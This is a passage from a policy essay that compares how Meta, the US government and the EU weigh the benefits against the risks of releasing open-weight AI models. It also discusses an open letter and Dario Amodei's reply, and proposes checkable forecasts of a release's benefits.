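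Filtering doesn't permanently prevent either beneficial or harmful uses. Many viral genomes are public, and a skilled team could fine-tune Evo 2 on them to design a vaccine or to do harm.

### Meta's framework

Meta's rules for releasing its most advanced models mention benefits. The first version, published in February 2025 (Meta, 2025), differs in several ways from version 2 of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026.

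| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the critical-risk group | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Model in the high-risk group | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Benefits in release decisions | Meta "will take into account both potential risks and benefits" for models below the critical level | That sentence is gone, but a general section on benefits remains |
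| Review | No fixed date | At least every 12 months |

The change for high-risk models is smaller than it looks. The first version also told staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, at which Meta could release the model, and version 2 requires the same reduction before deployment. This reduction can be very hard to achieve for published weights, because Meta's testers have to consider attackers who retrain the model, and Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training.

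Dropping the sentence on benefits matters more for measurement. In version 2, Meta still says that it's important to consider benefits, but calls quantifying them "an imperfect science" because benefits and risks emerge gradually, many effects are hard to measure, and people disagree about how much economic gains matter. All three reasons are true, but the first two apply to risk as well, and Meta sets numerical thresholds for risk but not for benefit. For example, a model that solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges, given ten attempts at each, has to face harder tests.

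Two other parts of version 2 could produce one. When Meta plans a model, its staff write down the benefits they expect from it. Meta promises a public report for each major release covering risks, test results, safeguards and the reasons for deployment, but it doesn't commit to including the expected benefits. Publishing them would take very little work. Meta also promises to study how any model with strong hacking skills would affect defenders compared with attackers, which would measure benefit and risk on the same task.

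In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pledged to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models were needed to challenge Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026). On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open. The company said that it had given the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and that the model had met the company's release criteria (Mint, *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, 2026). According to Mint, the criteria come from the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which may be a newer version of an earlier framework or only a new name for it.

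The pledge came two months before the release, which suggests that broad arguments about competition and power set the direction and the risk tests were a final check. Meta's strongest case for a marginal benefit would be that the model helps organisations that can't use Chinese models, since it called Muse Spark Open the most powerful open-weight model that any US company had released. The model may also help organisations with less expensive hardware. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so an evaluator could count the offices that can afford those but not a server.

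Meta had already published risk tests for the closed version, but its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assesses the model only as deployed inside Meta's own AI assistant. Under version 2, Meta has to update such a report when it moves a model from closed deployment to open release. Expected benefits should also change then, because the weights reach different people than the assistant does.

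### The US government

The US government came closest to weighing risks against benefits in July 2024, when NTIA reported on models with widely available weights. Its staff described marginal risks and benefits under headings such as public safety, geopolitics and competition. They concluded that both were extremely difficult to quantify and recommended monitoring instead of restrictions. They published their reasons and cited comments from companies and researchers.

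NTIA wanted the government to follow "leading indicators", which it defined as warning signs of risks that future open models might introduce. It mentioned assessing the ability of the best closed models and how risks and benefits evolve, but named no indicator of benefit. A government could use several that already exist, such as the number of hospitals running models on their own servers or the price of closed models that an open-weight release has matched.

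The report also shows that definitions can become outdated. It covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, following the executive order that prompted it, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NTIA warned that smaller models might eventually match larger ones, so a monitoring system based on size could miss both dangerous and useful releases.

In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which set up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August White House officials told AI companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people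 who confirmed the exemption. The White House had not published the framework then and, according to Bloomberg, might never do so.

The public therefore has no official explanation to assess. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that regulation would strangle innovation, but he did not estimate either effect. If officials reasoned that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, they were relying on a gap that the UK AI Security Institute estimated that July to be four to seven months in cybersecurity.

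Testing closed models could still provide the early warning that NTIA wanted, but the programme would not show how much more capable people could make a particular open-weight model by retraining it.

### The EU's AI Act

In the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024, lawmakers recognised that openly licensed software and models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. They therefore exempted developers of open general-purpose models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. To qualify, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

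The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of openly licensed models in this category must evaluate them, simulate attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. Anyone whose modifications significantly change a model's abilities or systemic risk takes on the duties of its provider.

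Lawmakers weighed the benefits once, for a whole class of models. The developer of a model that gives 400 hospitals their first usable assistant has the same duties as the developer of one that duplicates ten others, if both models used the same amount of computing power. This is simpler to enforce than a case-by-case assessment. Developers know the rules in advance and don't have to measure the benefit of a release to comply.

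The reporting duty is also harder for developers of open-weight models to fulfil, because they mostly learn of incidents from victims, security firms or the press.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026 about two dozen companies and organisations signed a letter urging US policymakers to protect open-weight models, according to AI News (2026). The letter had 235 signatories on 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and more than 270 as of 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the full text. Google and OpenAI signed. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

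The signatories wrote that open weights "expand access to the AI economy", strengthen competition and give customers more control. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall released weights, and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

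Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He denied ever seeking a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He did not accept that open weights always make safeguards easier to build, or that wide access always favours defenders over attackers. He thought the reverse was no less probable.

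The signatories gave no figures for any of these claims, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

| Claim in the letter | Amodei's view | What data exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access | Agrees | Good evidence of use in science and in Chinese hospitals, but little on poorer countries |
| More competition | Agrees for some uses | Hosted open-weight models were much cheaper in 2025, but whether they pushed down closed prices is unproven |
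| More control for customers | Agrees | Hospitals run models on their own servers, and one oncology study shows the danger of a forced change of model |
| Stronger defence | Disputes that it outweighs the help to attackers | The Hugging Face investigation and studies of refusals show gains; the Firefox tests show a matching danger |
| Easier development of safeguards | Disputes | Researchers have found and repaired weaknesses using weights, but others have stripped safeguards from thousands of models |

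Data support the first three claims, though most of the data cover open-weight models as a group. The other two concern a balance between two effects that nobody has measured on the same scale. The signatories supported the last claim mainly by comparison with open-source software, where wide inspection has helped people find flaws. The argument is weaker for models, because an attacker can keep using an old version after developers fix a flaw.

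Amodei's main counterexample, biology, also rests on argument rather than measurement. He worries that capable models could let people quickly weaponise pandemic viruses with widely available materials, while defending against one would take years. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same capabilities at the same time would favour attackers in biology, regardless of the effect in cybersecurity.

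Amodei's argument against a ban comes closer to a proper comparison of benefit and risk. Some US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei pointed out that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Such a ban would therefore give up much of the benefit to those businesses and leave the risk almost unchanged.

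He proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks the results should settle the dispute over open models, with the answer "not assumed in advance". The tests he lists cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. They would help settle the dispute about defenders only if the testers also gave the models defensive tasks. A biology test, for instance, could measure how much a model speeds up vaccine design as well as how much it helps someone make a virus.

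### Following up a release

None of the developers in the cases above published a checkable forecast of what its release would achieve. Medical researchers register the outcomes they intend to measure before a trial starts, so that they can't choose flattering ones afterwards. A developer could do something similar with little effort by depositing its forecast with a university or standards body before releasing the weights, then publishing the forecast the same day as the weights.

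For the hospital example, the forecast might look like this.

| Forecast before release | How to check it | When | What the result changes next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hospitals replace their older model and each save 300 more hours a month | Staff time records at a sample of hospitals that agreed beforehand | Month 3 | The hours assumed for each hospital |
| 100 hospitals with no model adopt this one | A survey that includes hospitals that didn't adopt it | Month 3 | Whether to count such hospitals at all |
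| A substitute arrives in six months | The first open-weight model to match it on the same tests and the same server | The day it appears | The wait assumed for a substitute |
| Criminals carry out about 10 extra intrusions a month | Security firms' reports naming the model, compared with those naming older models | Month 6 | The risk estimate |
| Outsiders find no dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed | Independent evaluators working with the published weights | Months 1, 3 and 6 | Whether to stage the next release and test it for longer |

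Suppose that 240 hospitals replaced their older model and saved 250 hours a month each. Suppose also that only 20 of the hospitals without a model adopted this one, saving the expected 1,000 hours a month each, and that a substitute arrived after four months. The release would have saved 320,000 hours, worth $32 million, instead of the forecast $114 million. Correcting the errors one at a time attributes $38 million of the $82 million shortfall to the early substitute, $32 million to the shortage of new adopters, and $12 million to the smaller gains at the other hospitals.

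The developer can't take the weights back, but it can use the result when it decides about its next model. Suppose it forecasts a $100 million benefit from publishing that model and a 0.5% added chance of the $10 billion attack. The expected loss is $50 million, so publishing looks worthwhile. If the benefit is again 28% of the forecast, or $28 million, publishing would have an expected net loss of $22 million. A staged release that kept 80% of the benefit and removed 90% of the risk would still have an expected net benefit of about $17 million.

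Scaling by 28% is crude, and it would be better for the developer to correct each assumption, for example by finding out why 80 hospitals didn't adopt the model. One disappointing release could be bad luck, but if several fall short in the same way, the developer should stop trusting its forecasts when the evidence is unclear. Before each release, it should also say what result would lead it to release the next model in stages, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

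The review schedule has to match how quickly open-weight models replace one another. Meta reviews its framework yearly, which is reasonable for general rules, but by the next review a model may have had a substitute for eight months or more, and Meta may have published several other models.

By default, developers can see very little of how people use their open-weight models. GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page recorded 410,074 downloads in a month, but downloads can differ widely from the number of users. The page also listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, which suggests that people who published their versions were mostly trying to fit the model onto smaller machines. None of these figures show what anyone did with the model. A developer that wants evidence of outcomes therefore has to recruit hospitals or firms before release, while it can still offer them early access.

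Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals of risk. A developer can look at how people abuse similar closed services, examine publicly posted modified versions, and share incident reports with other companies. It can also try to mark a model so that others can trace its copies, but a determined user can remove such marks. Z.ai could turn its list of flaws into a measure of benefit by adding the date each project installed a fix.

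None of this can check a forecast that a $10 billion attack has a 0.2% chance of happening, since six months without such an attack would be consistent with most forecasts. But the developer can check the steps that lead up to such an attack. If outsiders show within weeks that the model can do something the developer thought it couldn't, as may have happened with GLM-5.3 and Firefox, the developer should raise its estimate for the next model before anyone is harmed.
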